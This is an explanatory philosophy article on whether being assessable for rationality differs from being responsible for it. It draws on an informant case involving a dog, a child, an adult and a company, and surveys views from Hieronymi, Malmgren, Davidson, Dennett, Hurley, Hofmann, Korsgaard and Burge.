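# Being assessable for rationality and being responsible for it: what separates two kinds of agent

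## What is the difference between being assessable for rationality and being responsible for it?

Rationality is a standard for attitudes such as beliefs and intentions, but not for sensations such as headaches. An agent has *rational evaluability* if an observer can correctly call its beliefs and intentions rational or irrational. It has *rational responsibility* if others can fairly ask it to justify its beliefs and intentions, and criticise it if it cannot. The literature has no settled names for these two statuses, and some philosophers think that no agent has one without the other. Much of the debate concerns *reflective self-assessment*, which is judging whether one's own beliefs, intentions or reasoning are well supported. A common view is that the capacity for reflective self-assessment makes an agent rationally responsible.

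A simple case shows why the two questions might get different answers. One of two closed boxes holds food, and an informant points to the one on the left. He has done this many times and has been wrong about as often as right, so his pointing is no more reliable than a coin toss. A dog, a four-year-old, an adult and a company have all followed his record. The company keeps it on file, and forms its view when the managers adopt the informant's word as the firm's position. Whether a company can literally believe anything is a further question, but we can assume for now that it can. All four come to believe that the food is in the left box, and none has any other evidence.

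The same complaint seems to apply to all four beliefs. The record favours neither box, so none of the believers has any ground for picking the left one. This would be true even if the food turned out to be there, because a guess isn't better supported just because it turns out to be right. If the informant had been right nineteen times in twenty, all four beliefs would have been well supported.

The demand "Why did you trust him?" applies less evenly to these agents. The adult owes an answer, and if she has none, others can tell her she was gullible. The company can answer through a spokesman, and an auditor might insist that it does. Nobody would seriously ask the dog. The four-year-old is hard to place because she may say "because he pointed", and it is unclear whether she is defending her belief or only reporting what happened. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*,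 ties responsibility to the ability to give an account of oneself and to ask others for theirs. Other intelligent animals may return a favour or retaliate for a harm, but Williams does not consider them responsible, because they cannot explain what they did and why.

Whether the demand is fair depends on the believer, not on who is asking. In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2013) calls openness to a request for one's reasons *answerability*, and on some theories we are responsible for our attitudes simply because we are answerable for them. The adult is answerable for her beliefs about the boxes even if the stranger asking has no business doing so, or shares no language with her. A creature that could not think about its own states of mind, by contrast, could not understand a question about its reasons for them. Hieronymi adds that the question need not mention the mind, since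 one can ask for evidence that the butler did it without asking why anyone believes it. The believer must be able to think about reasons, which may or may not require being able to think about one's own mind. A four-year-old might therefore be able to answer "How can you tell it's in there?" before she can answer "Why did you believe him?"

Philosophers also disagree about the grading. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, argue that other animals have rational beliefs too, and Melis and Blakey place the roots of epistemic rationality in what subjects do without reflecting. Forcehimes (2025), by contrast, in *A theory of assessability for reasonableness*, calls the attitudes of cognitively unsophisticated animals "areasonable", meaning neither reasonable nor unreasonable. He thinks the boundary is sharp. A child's control over her attitudes can grow by degrees,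 but Forcehimes thinks that anyone who calls one of her beliefs partly assessable misunderstands the notion.

Malmgren (2019), in *On fundamental responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. She holds that beliefs and intentions are rationally evaluable *because* we are responsible for them. She allows that small children deliberate in a primitive way, as when a child at the top of the stairs pictures herself falling and so intends to stay put. But she thinks small children and most animals lack the responsibility that grounds rational evaluability. If she is right, the dog's belief cannot be irrational, and neither can the four-year-old's if a four-year-old counts as a small child. Rational evaluability would then never occur without rational responsibility. The dispute is partly substantive and partly about what the word "irrational" conveys.

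### Three kinds of judgement

Sylvan's *Respect for Truth and the Normativity of Epistemic Rationality* sorts normative facts into evaluative, deontic and hypological ones. Evaluative judgements call something good or bad. Deontic judgements call an act or attitude required, permitted or forbidden. Hypological judgements (Michael Zimmerman's term) credit, criticise or excuse a person for an act or attitude. In the informant case, the three judgements are, respectively, "that is a poor belief, given the record", "you ought not to believe that" and "you are open to criticism for believing it".

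An evaluative judgement can be true of things that nobody would hold to account. A blunt knife is a bad knife because it cuts poorly, though it has broken no rule. The dog's belief could be bad in much the same way, if it does poorly what beliefs are for. McHugh gives a parallel moral example in *Attitudinal Control*. Loyalty is good in a dog, but no moral norm requires dogs to be loyal, because they cannot respond to moral norms.

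Deontic and hypological judgements can also differ. Suppose someone has forged the record to make the informant look nearly infallible. If facts a person cannot know still count as reasons, the adult has strong reason not to rely on him, but she deserves no criticism if she does. Sylvan calls this "blameless violation" and pairs it with "praiseless nonviolation". An example of the second is an adult who keeps an open mind about the boxes only because she was not listening. She believes nothing she ought not to believe, but she earns no credit for it.

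An agent can also escape criticism if no norm applies to it. Malmgren points out that she is blameless for being over forty because there is no rule about ageing, not because she has an excuse for breaking one. Either the dog's belief violates a norm and the dog has a permanent excuse, or norms of belief do not apply to dogs. Nobody criticises the dog in either case, so our reluctance to criticise it doesn't show which description is correct.

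Whether a belief can be irrational without its holder being responsible for it therefore depends on which of the three judgements someone makes in calling it irrational. If the judgement is evaluative, the dog's belief can be irrational even though the dog is responsible for nothing. Malmgren takes rational evaluation to involve deontic norms, and argues that such a norm applies only to agents who can be responsible for the kind of behaviour it governs. Her conclusion about children and animals follows from this. Sylvan goes further and treats rationality as primarily a hypological notion, because "irrational" in its ordinary sense is a strong criticism of a person. On that reading, calling the dog irrational already means holding it responsible. The claim that all four beliefs can be graded is safest if it means only that each is a poor belief, given what its holder has seen. The case alone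 does not settle whether a belief that is poor in this way counts as irrational.

### Coherence and response to evidence

Philosophers commonly distinguish two standards for assessing an agent, which Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, call structural and substantive rationality. An agent is structurally rational when its attitudes fit together, and substantively rational when they are reasonable in light of its evidence.

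Their main example is Tom, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. The belief that he is Superman goes against his evidence. Tom also believes that he himself cannot fly, having tried several times. This belief is well supported, but it makes his beliefs inconsistent, since all three cannot be true. His brother Tim shares the Superman beliefs and concludes that he can fly. Tim has more beliefs that go against the evidence than Tom does, but his beliefs are consistent. Tim is therefore less rational than Tom in one sense and more rational in another, and Fogal and Worsnip argue that we can respect both judgments only by keeping the two standards separate. Others resist the division, including John Broome, who takes rationality to consist in coherence alone.

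Both standards apply to intentions as well as beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Structural Rationality* describes someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this requires getting on the bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike. This person is incoherent, no matter how sensible the shopping trip is. Fogal and Worsnip describe Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, which gives her little pleasure and serves no other purpose. She has no good reason for the intention, which is a substantive failing. If she also knows that counting requires keeping track of the number so far, but cannot be bothered to do so, she is incoherent too, even though she has no good reason to keep track.

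Responding to evidence is different from getting things right. In one of their cases, a barman serves petrol that looks and smells exactly like the gin and tonic the customer ordered. In another, the petrol looks and smells like petrol and is in a mechanic's garage. Both drinkers mistakenly believe that the glass holds gin and tonic, but only the one in the garage is irrational. By this standard, the adult with the forged record is rational to trust the informant.

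All four believers in the original case fail the evidential standard. Whether any of them is also incoherent depends on what else they believe. An adult who believes, against the whole record, that the informant is infallible may be coherent. An adult who thinks his pointing is worthless, knows that she has no other grounds for believing that the food is on the left, and still believes it is incoherent. The dog presumably cannot be incoherent in that way, since this requires beliefs about what supports what. Some requirements of coherence therefore apply only to agents with some capacity for reflection, which is one reason why evaluability and self-assessment are easy to confuse. But neither standard includes a demand for reasons or anyone's entitlement to make one.

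### Moral responsibility, blame and voluntary control

"Responsible" here means answerable for one's own reasons. We are answerable in this way for beliefs, which we can justify, but not for headaches, which we can only explain. Hieronymi (2019), in *Agency and Responsibility*, concedes that this is not a natural use of the word and distinguishes it from several everyday uses. Extreme heat can be responsible for an engine failure, meaning that it caused the failure. Feeding the dog can be someone's responsibility, meaning their job. A person can be responsible for a delay, meaning at fault for it, and a responsible adult is someone whom others may fine or punish. We also hold people responsible when we respond to their good or ill will with gratitude or resentment, which the philosopher Peter Strawson called reactive attitudes.

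In that chapter she also says that even a person can be answerable without being a fit target of resentment. She cites Strawson's exemptions, such as immaturity and pathology, as evidence. In the 2013 article, she had held that anyone who is answerable is also responsible in the sense that opens them to such reactions. The informant case supports separating the two. The adult's belief about the box shows no ill will and wrongs nobody, so there is nothing to resent, but it is still fair to ask her, "Why did you trust him?" Rational responsibility also doesn't imply that anything has gone wrong. An adult who ignored the pointing and kept an open mind is as answerable for that as the gullible adult is for her belief.

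Voluntary control is a more tempting requirement, because it is natural to think that people answer only for what they can choose. McHugh lays out the difficulty as four claims that are each plausible and cannot all be true:

- Prescriptive norms govern our beliefs, as they govern our actions.
- If such norms govern our beliefs, we can be responsible for our beliefs.
- Responsibility for beliefs requires the same kind of control over them as we have over our actions.
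- We do not have that kind of control over our beliefs.

The last claim is supported by the fact that incentives do not work on belief. Someone who stands to gain a great deal by believing that the sky is green may try hard to believe it and fail. McHugh denies that responsibility requires voluntary control, and his best evidence comes from intentions. Hieronymi imagines a man whose partner would be happy if he merely intended to marry her, even if the wedding never happened. To please her, he would gladly form the intention, but he cannot as long as he is unwilling to go through with the marriage. So intentions are not under voluntary control either, and if we were not responsible for them, it would be hard to see how we could be responsible for the actions that carry them out. This is a strong argument against requiring voluntary control, but it leaves open whether responsibility requires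 some other kind of control, as McHugh himself thinks it does.

An attitude can also be bad without its holder being at fault. McHugh's example is the paranoid delusion, a belief that its holder keeps despite any counterevidence, often by taking that evidence as confirmation. The delusion is about as bad as a belief can be, but McHugh argues that the sufferer is not responsible for it because they are unable to recognise reasons against it.

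Conversely, a person can be at fault for having a belief even if it is true and her reasons for it are excellent. Hieronymi describes a member of a prize committee who is not supposed to learn who the candidates are, but who stays in a conversation she should have left and comes to believe that candidate four is Jones. Hieronymi distinguishes two responsibilities here. The committee member is answerable for the belief in the usual way, and can meet any request for evidence about candidate four. She is also responsible for failing to manage what she would come to know, much as an owner is responsible for a dog's misbehaviour without being expected to give reasons for it. Rational responsibility is the first kind, which concerns the reasons for the belief itself.

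### The reflective view

According to a common line of thought, which Hieronymi describes in order to reject, we are responsible for ourselves and our actions because we are aware of ourselves and can reflect on our thoughts and change them. Less sophisticated creatures lack these abilities, so they are not responsible. Applied to rationality, this becomes the *reflective view*, which holds that agents are rationally responsible because they can reflect on and assess themselves. Its best-known model is Tyler Burge's critical reasoner, whose reasoning is guided by appreciating and assessing reasons as reasons.

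The view contains two claims, and an argument against one may not count against the other. The *necessity* claim is that no agent is rationally responsible without the capacity for self-assessment. A counterexample would be a four-year-old who could fairly be criticised for trusting the informant but could not judge whether her own beliefs were well supported. The *sufficiency* claim is that any agent with the capacity is rationally responsible. A counterexample would be an adult who sees that her trust in the informant is baseless but whose judgments of this kind never affect what she believes, if we concluded that she was not responsible for believing the informant. Hieronymi borrows a similar example from Kant, a creature that can contemplate its own happy state while instinct controls its movements.

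Philosophers who give reflection a role do not always accept both claims, or mean the same capacity. Malmgren calls her position a version of the reflective view, but she denies that reflection is enough. The state must also be one that deliberation can produce directly, which is true of a belief but not of a headache. The capacities she requires are those for telling, with moderate reliability, what one believes or intends and for what reasons, which is less than self-assessment. A person might know that she believes the food is on the left, and that she believes it because the informant pointed, without asking whether his pointing was a good reason.

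Both claims are about having a capacity, not exercising it. The adult in the case may have glanced at the pointing finger and walked to the left box without a thought. If responsibility required an actual act of self-assessment, carelessness would excuse her and anyone else. Nor could anyone meet the requirement for all their beliefs, because a judgement that a belief is well supported is itself a belief, which would need its own assessment, and so on without end. Malmgren gives the same kind of reason for thinking that our beliefs could not all come from deliberation. So defenders of the reflective view do better to say that the adult is responsible because she could have assessed her trust in the informant, whether or not she did. The company may be in the same position if it has an audit department that never opened the informant's file.

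Lacking the capacity is more serious than failing to use it, as Malmgren illustrates with ladybugs. A walker who steps on a ladybug she did not see has an excuse on that occasion. If ladybugs were imperceptible to everyone and left no trace, no norm against stepping on them would apply to us. Malmgren thinks the same is true of attitudes. An occasional blameless failure to notice what one believes, or why, is an excuse, whereas a thorough and blameless inability to notice such things is an exemption. It therefore matters whether the four-year-old cannot yet judge how good her reasons are, or can but seldom does. That is largely an empirical question. If the necessity claim is true, it is fair to ask her "Why did you trust him?" only if she can judge how good her reasons are.

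## What makes an agent's beliefs and intentions assessable for rationality?

A thermostat with a faulty sensor keeps heating a room that is already warm. It is a bad thermostat, but nobody thinks it is being unreasonable. It lacks something an agent needs to be assessable for rationality, so one way to find the lower threshold is to ask what is missing.

A thermostat may lack states that represent the world. A belief represents things as being a certain way, and is false if they are not that way. The thermostat has something similar, since its sensor's reading varies with the temperature and can be wrong. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, thinks this is not enough. He says it would be easy to build a machine that moves into sunny places, avoids the shade and even puts on sunglasses, but we would not attribute a single thought to it. To believe that the sun is shining, a creature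 must understand what it is for the sun to shine, which requires many other beliefs. Likewise, someone who wonders whether she is looking at a black snake must believe that snakes are animals, that they have no feet, and much else.

Beliefs also combine with goals, whereas the thermostat's reading only switches the boiler on or off. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry and leave it at home if she wants to get wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* uses Davidson's term "primary reason" for the belief and desire that together explain an action.

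Finally, an agent can hold a belief or intention because of something that supports it. Hofmann (2024), in *Rationality and Reflection*, uses this feature to distinguish beliefs, desires and intentions from pains and perceptual experiences. Holding a belief because of what supports it must involve more than causation, since a blow to the head could also cause someone to believe that the food is in the left box. But it may not require a judgement about one's reasons. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, suggests that there is an unreflective way of taking premises to support a conclusion. Much of the disagreement about the threshold concerns how much an agent must understand to hold a belief for a reason.

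### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive answer. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from the physics of its circuits, or from the design of its program. It is much easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the position and will make a sensible move. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance, and holds that a believer is simply a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively. He applied it even to a thermostat, which we can describe as believing that the room is too cold and wanting it warmer. This description adds little because the mechanism is so simple, but Dennett saw only a difference of degree between the thermostat and us.

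On this view, anything with beliefs is open to rational assessment, because taking the stance means working out what the system ought to believe and do in its situation. The stance must still allow for some irrationality. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) argues that to count as an agent, a creature must do some, but not necessarily all, of what its beliefs and desires make appropriate. If it did none of these things, we would have no grounds for attributing beliefs and desires to it, and no creature with a finite mind could do all of them.

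The main doubt about Dennett's test is that a useful description might not be true. Couto (2022) separates the question of whether attributing beliefs to an animal helps us predict its behaviour better from the question of whether it has beliefs. We could say that a heat-seeking missile believes its target has turned left, but we could explain its path just as well without mentioning belief. Dennett could reply that we have no such alternative for a dog, and that a pattern we need to explain its behaviour is real enough. Even so, his test is so easy to pass that a faulty thermostat could count as having a belief that goes against its evidence, and calling it irrational would then mean little more than saying it is malfunctioning.

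### Norms for intentions

A dog chasing a ball has a goal, but it may not have an intention of the kind philosophers assess for rationality. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats intentions as parts of plans and holds them to two norms. *Consistency* requires that an agent could carry out all her intentions together if her beliefs were true. Someone who intends to spend all of Saturday in Leeds and all of it in Paris violates this norm. *Means-end coherence* requires an agent who intends an end to intend the steps she believes are necessary for it, once she believes she must settle on them now. Someone who intends to buy groceries and believes she must settle now on cycling to the shop, but does not intend to get on the bike, violates this norm.

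Bratman derives both norms from what plans are for. People cannot deliberate afresh at every moment, so they settle some matters in advance and leave the details for later. A plan to be in Paris on Saturday helps someone organise her week only if it fits her other plans and she fills in the steps, such as buying a ticket. Desires don't have to fit together in this way, so she can want to spend Saturday in Leeds and also want to spend it in Paris without being irrational.

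The consistency norm does not apply to every goal that a person pursues. Bratman imagines someone who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. She knows that the games are linked so that she cannot hit both. She would be glad to hit either, so it makes sense to aim at both to improve her chances. But if she intended to hit each target, her intentions would be inconsistent. Bratman concludes that she intends neither, although she is trying for each.

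A dog that pursues two incompatible goals might not have inconsistent intentions, because it has no plans. It is easier to see how means-end coherence could apply to a dog, since a creature can fail to take a step it knows is necessary without having decided anything in advance.

### Davidson's argument from surprise

Davidson sets the threshold much higher than Dennett. He argues that only creatures with language have beliefs. Since he thinks that all other attitudes depend on belief, a creature without language has no intentions to assess either. The best-known version of the argument comes from his essay "Rational Animals" (1982):

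- A creature has beliefs only if it can be surprised.
- To be surprised, it must think that something it believed was false.
- It cannot think this without the concept of belief, so every believer has that concept.
- Only a creature with language has the concept of belief.
- Therefore only creatures with language have beliefs.

Davidson thinks a believer must be able to make mistakes from its own point of view. He describes someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and finds none. She is surprised because she sees that she was wrong. An earthworm that eats poison makes a mistake only from an observer's point of view, because it simply responded to a stimulus and did not take the poison for food.

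Davidson's reason for the first step is that a belief can be true or false, and that nobody can have one without understanding that it might be false. But a belief might be capable of being false even if its holder has no idea of falsity, just as a map can be inaccurate even if the traveller using it doesn't know that maps can be wrong. Davidson grants that a creature could make a "map" of its surroundings without having the idea that it was a map, but he denies that it would have beliefs. He says that if telling things apart were enough for having concepts, even sunflowers would have the concepts of day and night. This is a good reason to think that having concepts takes more than telling things apart, but the further requirement might be something other than the idea of a false belief.

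The second step depends on what counts as surprise. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, cites an experiment in which the psychologist Karen Wynn put two toys behind a screen, one after the other, while infants watched. Infants as young as five months looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one toy. If this is surprise, surprise does not require language. Davidson could say that it is not surprise, because the infants may have had no thought about their earlier beliefs. But then it is unclear why every believer must be capable of surprise, and this is the weakest point in the argument. A dog that expects food in the left box and finds it empty may simply replace one belief about the box with another.

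Roskies finds a similar problem with "the concept of belief". On a demanding reading, a creature has the concept only if it can attribute false beliefs to others, which many psychologists think children cannot do until about the age of four. Children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they have beliefs before they have the concept. Other researchers think infants understand false belief before they can talk, but if so, the concept does not require language. On a weaker reading, a creature has the concept if it understands that things may not be as it takes them to be. This reading makes it more plausible that all believers have the concept, but less plausible that the concept requires language. Roskies concludes that the premises are all true only if "the concept of belief" changes meaning between them, which makes the argument invalid.

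Davidson defends the step to language with what he calls triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. Suppose a child calls a fox "dog", and a parent looking at the same animal corrects her. The child can compare her response with the parent's, and so acquire the idea that a response can be wrong. Roskies objects that joint action or gesture might work as well as speech. She adds that I cannot compare my response with yours unless I already take you to be part of a world outside my mind. If so, triangulation cannot be the original source of my idea of such a world.

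Davidson also has an argument from the content of beliefs. He uses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak, but we can't tell from its behaviour whether it thinks of the oak as an oak, as a tree or in some other way. Couto takes this to show that Davidson is a sceptic, who thinks only that we can never confirm that animals have beliefs. Davidson did call the link between thought and speech "a proposal we need not accept" in an early essay. But in "The Problem of Objectivity" (1995), he says outright that thought requires the concept of objective truth, and that only creatures that communicate can have that concept.

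Whether two beliefs conflict depends on their precise content, so it is hard to call a dog inconsistent if we cannot say exactly what it believes. It is easier to say that a belief lacks support. The dog's belief in the informant case lacks support regardless of how the dog thinks of the left box.

### Belief as a commitment

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), connects belief even more closely with language. A trainer could teach a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and the parrot might be as reliable as a human observer. Brandom thinks only the human makes a claim. She knows that a red thing is coloured and not green, and what would count for or against its being red. The parrot merely responds differently to different things, much as iron rusts in wet surroundings.

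On Brandom's view, to believe something is to undertake a commitment. The believer is committed to what follows from her belief, and others may ask her to show that she is entitled to it. He thinks people are entitled to many beliefs by default, so they don't have to defend them until someone has grounds for a challenge. But a creature that nobody could properly challenge would, on this view, have no beliefs in the full sense, even if we found it useful to describe it as having some.

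If believing already means being open to a demand for reasons, any agent whose beliefs are assessable for rationality is also answerable for them. On this view, a dog is neither assessable nor answerable. Davidson's view only narrows the gap between being assessable and being answerable, since it requires a believer to have the concept of a false belief but not to judge how good her reasons are. A talkative three-year-old might therefore have irrational beliefs before anyone could fairly ask her to defend them. Still, she would already have some ability to think about her own beliefs, which is part of what the reflective view requires for responsibility.

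Brandom's account fits assertion better than belief. Someone who says that the food is on the left gives others her word, and they can hold her to it. It is less clear that she commits herself to anything if she forms the belief and tells nobody. His view also makes it hard to explain how children learn to give reasons, because if they have no beliefs until they can take part in that practice, their early training cannot appeal to anything they already believe.

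### Reasons that belong to the animal

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley accepts two of Davidson's conditions for acting on a reason but denies that an agent needs language to meet them. The first, which she calls holism, requires perceptions and goals to combine flexibly, so that an animal can try different means to the same end. The second, normativity, requires that the animal can make mistakes.

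Hurley thinks that a thermostat has a simple kind of holism, because it produces different outputs in different conditions to reach the same target. But it cannot make a mistake. If it heats the room to 25 degrees, nothing about the device itself makes this a failed attempt at 20 rather than a successful attempt at 25. She suggests that a creature can make real mistakes if it has more complex control, such as the ability to predict the results of an action before taking it, together with a history that gives its behaviour a function. Natural selection can provide that history, and so create a difference between what the creature does and what it is supposed to do.

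Hurley admits that this is not conclusive. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that any past behaviour fits many different rules, so it is hard to say what makes someone a follower of one rule who has slipped rather than a follower of another. But Hurley points out that this is as much a problem for adults with language as for animals.

An animal's reasons may also be confined to one kind of situation. Hurley imagines a monkey that sees that A dominates B and B dominates C, and works out that A dominates C. The same monkey might be unable to use this kind of reasoning to work out which tree has the most fruit. Hurley thinks the monkey can still act for reasons of its own, and calls such abilities "islands of practical rationality". Hurley finds possible examples in experiments on chimpanzees.

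Human reasoning can be patchy too. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they must turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but 90 to 95 per cent chose D alone or D and 3. People do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and they have to look for cheats. Hurley allows that humans may have a general ability that they fail to use, whereas the monkey may have no such ability. But nobody concludes from people's failure with the letters and numbers that a person who catches a cheat had no reason for turning over the right card.

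Her argument is about reasons for action, and she is willing to suppose that reasons for belief require concepts that an agent can apply in any context. So even if she is right, it follows only that we can assess the dog's choice of the left box, not that we can assess its belief about the food.

In *Minimal rationality* (2006), Fred Dretske asks what it takes for an agent to do something for a reason, and distinguishes minimal from biological rationality. Behaviour is biologically rational if it serves the organism's needs, as blinking protects the eye. It is minimally rational if the agent does it because of what the agent thinks, even if the reason is a bad one. In one example, a bird eats a monarch butterfly, is sick, and later avoids a tasty butterfly that looks the same. The bird misses a meal by mistake, but it flies away because of what it has learned about butterflies that look like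 that. By contrast, a thermostat's reading controls the boiler only because an engineer connected the two.

Dretske therefore requires more of a believer than discrimination, but does not require it to have the idea of a false belief. Davidson would not accept this, since he denies that a creature has the concept of the inedible just because it has learned to avoid certain foods. Dretske's test is easy enough that very simple animals that learn from experience might pass it. But Davidson's objection works only if believing requires concepts in his demanding sense, which is what the two disagree about.

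Rational action may be harder to separate from self-awareness than Hurley suggests. Hegarty (2025) argues in *Practically Rational Animals* that if animals work out new means to their ends for themselves, they are probably self-conscious. This leaves open whether animals do so, and being self-conscious may require much less than assessing one's reasons.

### Responding to reasons without reflecting on them

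Hofmann extends the case to belief. His main opponent is John McDowell, who holds that a rational agent must be able to respond to reasons *as* reasons. McDowell thinks an animal that runs from danger does this only if it could step back and ask whether the danger is a sufficient reason for running. Matthew Boyle, who thinks rational minds differ in kind from those of other animals, holds a similar view. Hofmann agrees that rationality consists in responding properly to reasons, but denies that this requires any ability to reflect on them.

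His central argument is about ordinary adults. Suppose someone sees a grey object and comes to believe it is grey. For McDowell, her reason is that she sees that it is grey, and an illusion would not have given her the same support. Whether she is seeing or suffering an illusion depends partly on processes in her visual system that she cannot observe, so she cannot tell by introspection that she has this reason. If she had to ask someone else, perception would no longer be an independent source of knowledge. If she had to check the lighting, she would be relying on another perception, and the same question would arise about that one.

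A defender of McDowell could instead say that her reason is the fact that the object is grey. But to recognise this fact as a reason, she would first have to know that the object is grey, and that is the belief she is supposed to base on the fact. Hofmann concludes that McDowell's requirement would rule out much of our ordinary perceptual knowledge.

This is a strong objection to McDowell, but a defender of reflection could avoid it by treating the way the object looks as a good enough reason. A person can usually tell how something looks to her, even when she cannot tell whether she is seeing it correctly. Treating looks as reasons would also explain why the customer whose petrol looked and smelled like gin and tonic seemed rational.

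In *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, Hofmann considers whether responding to reasons requires the concept of belief. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to give up a belief that is not a reason to believe the opposite, such as learning that a source is unreliable. It may seem that a rational believer must be able to respond to undercutting defeaters, and that this requires the concept of belief. Hofmann imagines a parent who tells a child to ignore a thermometer whenever a red light is on. A child without the concept of belief might think the red light means that the temperature is different from the one shown. She would not understand that she shouldn't base a belief on the reading at all.

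Hofmann replies that someone can be a rational believer without being able to respond to undercutting defeaters. Rational action requires rational beliefs, and an agent gets these by forming beliefs for good reasons, not by discarding badly based ones. An agent without the ability to discard badly based beliefs can still lose beliefs in other ways. Someone who hears the doorbell believes that there is a person at the door *now*, and that belief lapses as time passes. If she opens the door and sees nobody, she has a reason to believe that nobody is there, and can drop her old belief without thinking about it as a belief.

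The informant's record is an undercutting defeater, because it undermines the pointing without giving any reason to think that the food is in the right-hand box. If Hofmann is right, a dog could have rational beliefs about the boxes, perhaps from smelling the food, but be unable to see that the record undermines the pointing. Its trust in the informant might reflect a limit on its rationality rather than a failure of it. But the dog might learn to ignore the pointing through repeated disappointment, without thinking about its own beliefs. Hofmann allows that a creature could in principle respond to undercutting defeaters in a way like this. If this dog could have done so and did not, the case for calling its belief irrational is stronger.

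Hofmann thinks reflection has value, because someone who knows that her reason is a good one is in a better position than someone who merely responds to it. He suggests that this further knowledge, or the ability to get it, may be what makes her responsible for her belief, though he says this is far from obvious.

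## Why has reflective self-assessment been taken as the mark of responsibility?

Hofmann leaves it open whether people are responsible for a belief because they can know that their reason for it is a good one. Other philosophers have defended similar views. Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard describe what a creature without reflection would lack, and Tyler Burge gives the most detailed argument that a critical reasoner must know its own mind.

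### Wantons and reflective distance

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt uses the term *wanton* for a creature that acts on whichever of its desires is strongest and, unlike a person, does not care which one that is. He compares two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, so when he takes the drug, he takes it against his will. The other also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them moves him. Frankfurt counts very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons.

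Frankfurt allows that a wanton, which takes no stand on its own desires, may reason well about how to get what it wants, and presumably it can also reason badly. We could then assess its reasoning, which would give the reflective view the gap it needs between being assessable and being responsible. But caring which desire one acts on is not the same as assessing reasons, and Frankfurt admits that a person may form such preferences capriciously.

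In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard connects reflective self-assessment to reasons, and applies the idea to beliefs as well as actions. She thinks that an animal attends only to the world, so its perceptions and desires lead it straight to beliefs and actions. A self-conscious creature can also attend to its own inclinations. When the informant points and the adult feels inclined to believe him, she can step back and ask whether his pointing is a reason to believe anything. Korsgaard thinks that once the adult can ask this, the strength of her inclination no longer settles whether to believe him.

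This would explain why it is fair to ask the adult, "Why did you trust him?" She let the pointing count as a reason when she could have refused, an option the dog never had. But people form most of their beliefs without stepping back, and Hieronymi denies that stepping back gives them the control it seems to give. The reflective view therefore needs an argument that the ability to step back matters even when people don't use it.

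### Burge's argument

Burge published his argument in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996), a symposium with Christopher Peacocke, and extended it in "Reason and the First Person" (1998). It can be set out in seven steps:

1. A critical reasoner must sometimes review its own beliefs, intentions and reasoning.
2. If the review reasonably finds that an attitude is badly supported, the reasoner at once has some reason to change that attitude.
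3. This is true only if the review and the attitude belong to the same point of view.
4. They would not belong to the same point of view if the reasoner knew its attitudes only as an observer might know them.
5. So a critical reasoner must know some of its attitudes in another way.
6. To understand its own reasoning, it must also distinguish the attitudes that its verdicts give it immediate reason to change from those that they do not.
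7. The concept "I" marks this distinction, so a reasoner that fully understands its own reasoning needs that concept.

One possible objection to the first step is that a person could be critical only of other people. Sorgiovanni (2019), in *The Agential Point of View*, reports Burge's answer that assessing others involves commitments of one's own. When the adult criticises the four-year-old for trusting the informant, she relies on the principle that a source no more reliable than a coin toss gives no support for a belief. If she were not inclined to apply such standards to her own judgements, Burge would not call her a critical reasoner.

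Comparing one's own beliefs with someone else's makes the second step clearer. In Burge's example, a person believes that someone is guilty, then reasonably concludes that this belief rests entirely on bad reasoning. That conclusion gives her a reason to drop the belief or look for better grounds, without any further premise. Suppose instead that the adult in the informant case concludes that her neighbour has no good grounds for believing that the food is on the left. She may have thought carefully and still be wrong, because he may have smelled the food. Even if she is right, she must still change his mind, perhaps by showing him the informant's record.

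Sorgiovanni explains why the review and the belief must share a point of view. He thinks Burge relies on the norm that if you reasonably judge that it is reasonable for you to believe something, you ought to believe it. No such norm connects your judgements with another person's beliefs, since you may be wrong about what else that person believes. But if you knew your own beliefs only by observing yourself, you could make the same mistake about them, however careful you were, and your judgements would have no more authority over your own beliefs than over the other person's.

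Perception allows mistakes that are nobody's fault. In an example from Begby's review of *Cognition through Understanding*, a collection of Burge's essays, a well-placed mirror makes someone think that an apple is in front of him when it is behind him, even though his eyes are working perfectly. Burge calls this a *brute error*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he thinks some self-knowledge leaves no room for such errors. A person can still be wrong about what she believes, but only if she misuses her ability to know her own mind or that ability malfunctions.

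Burge does not say how we get this knowledge, but he argues that we have a right to rely on it. In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler traces this right to our obligations. Rational agents ought to make their beliefs fit their evidence, and sometimes they can do so only by reviewing what they believe. Since agents cannot be obliged to do what they are unable to do, they must be entitled to the judgements about their own beliefs that such a review requires.

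According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, Peacocke raised a dilemma about Burge's argument. We may be entitled to judgements about our own beliefs because critical reasoning needs them, as Burge thinks, or they may be able to play that role only because we are already entitled to them. If the second is true, Burge has given a reason to think that critical reasoners have the entitlement, but has not explained where it comes from.

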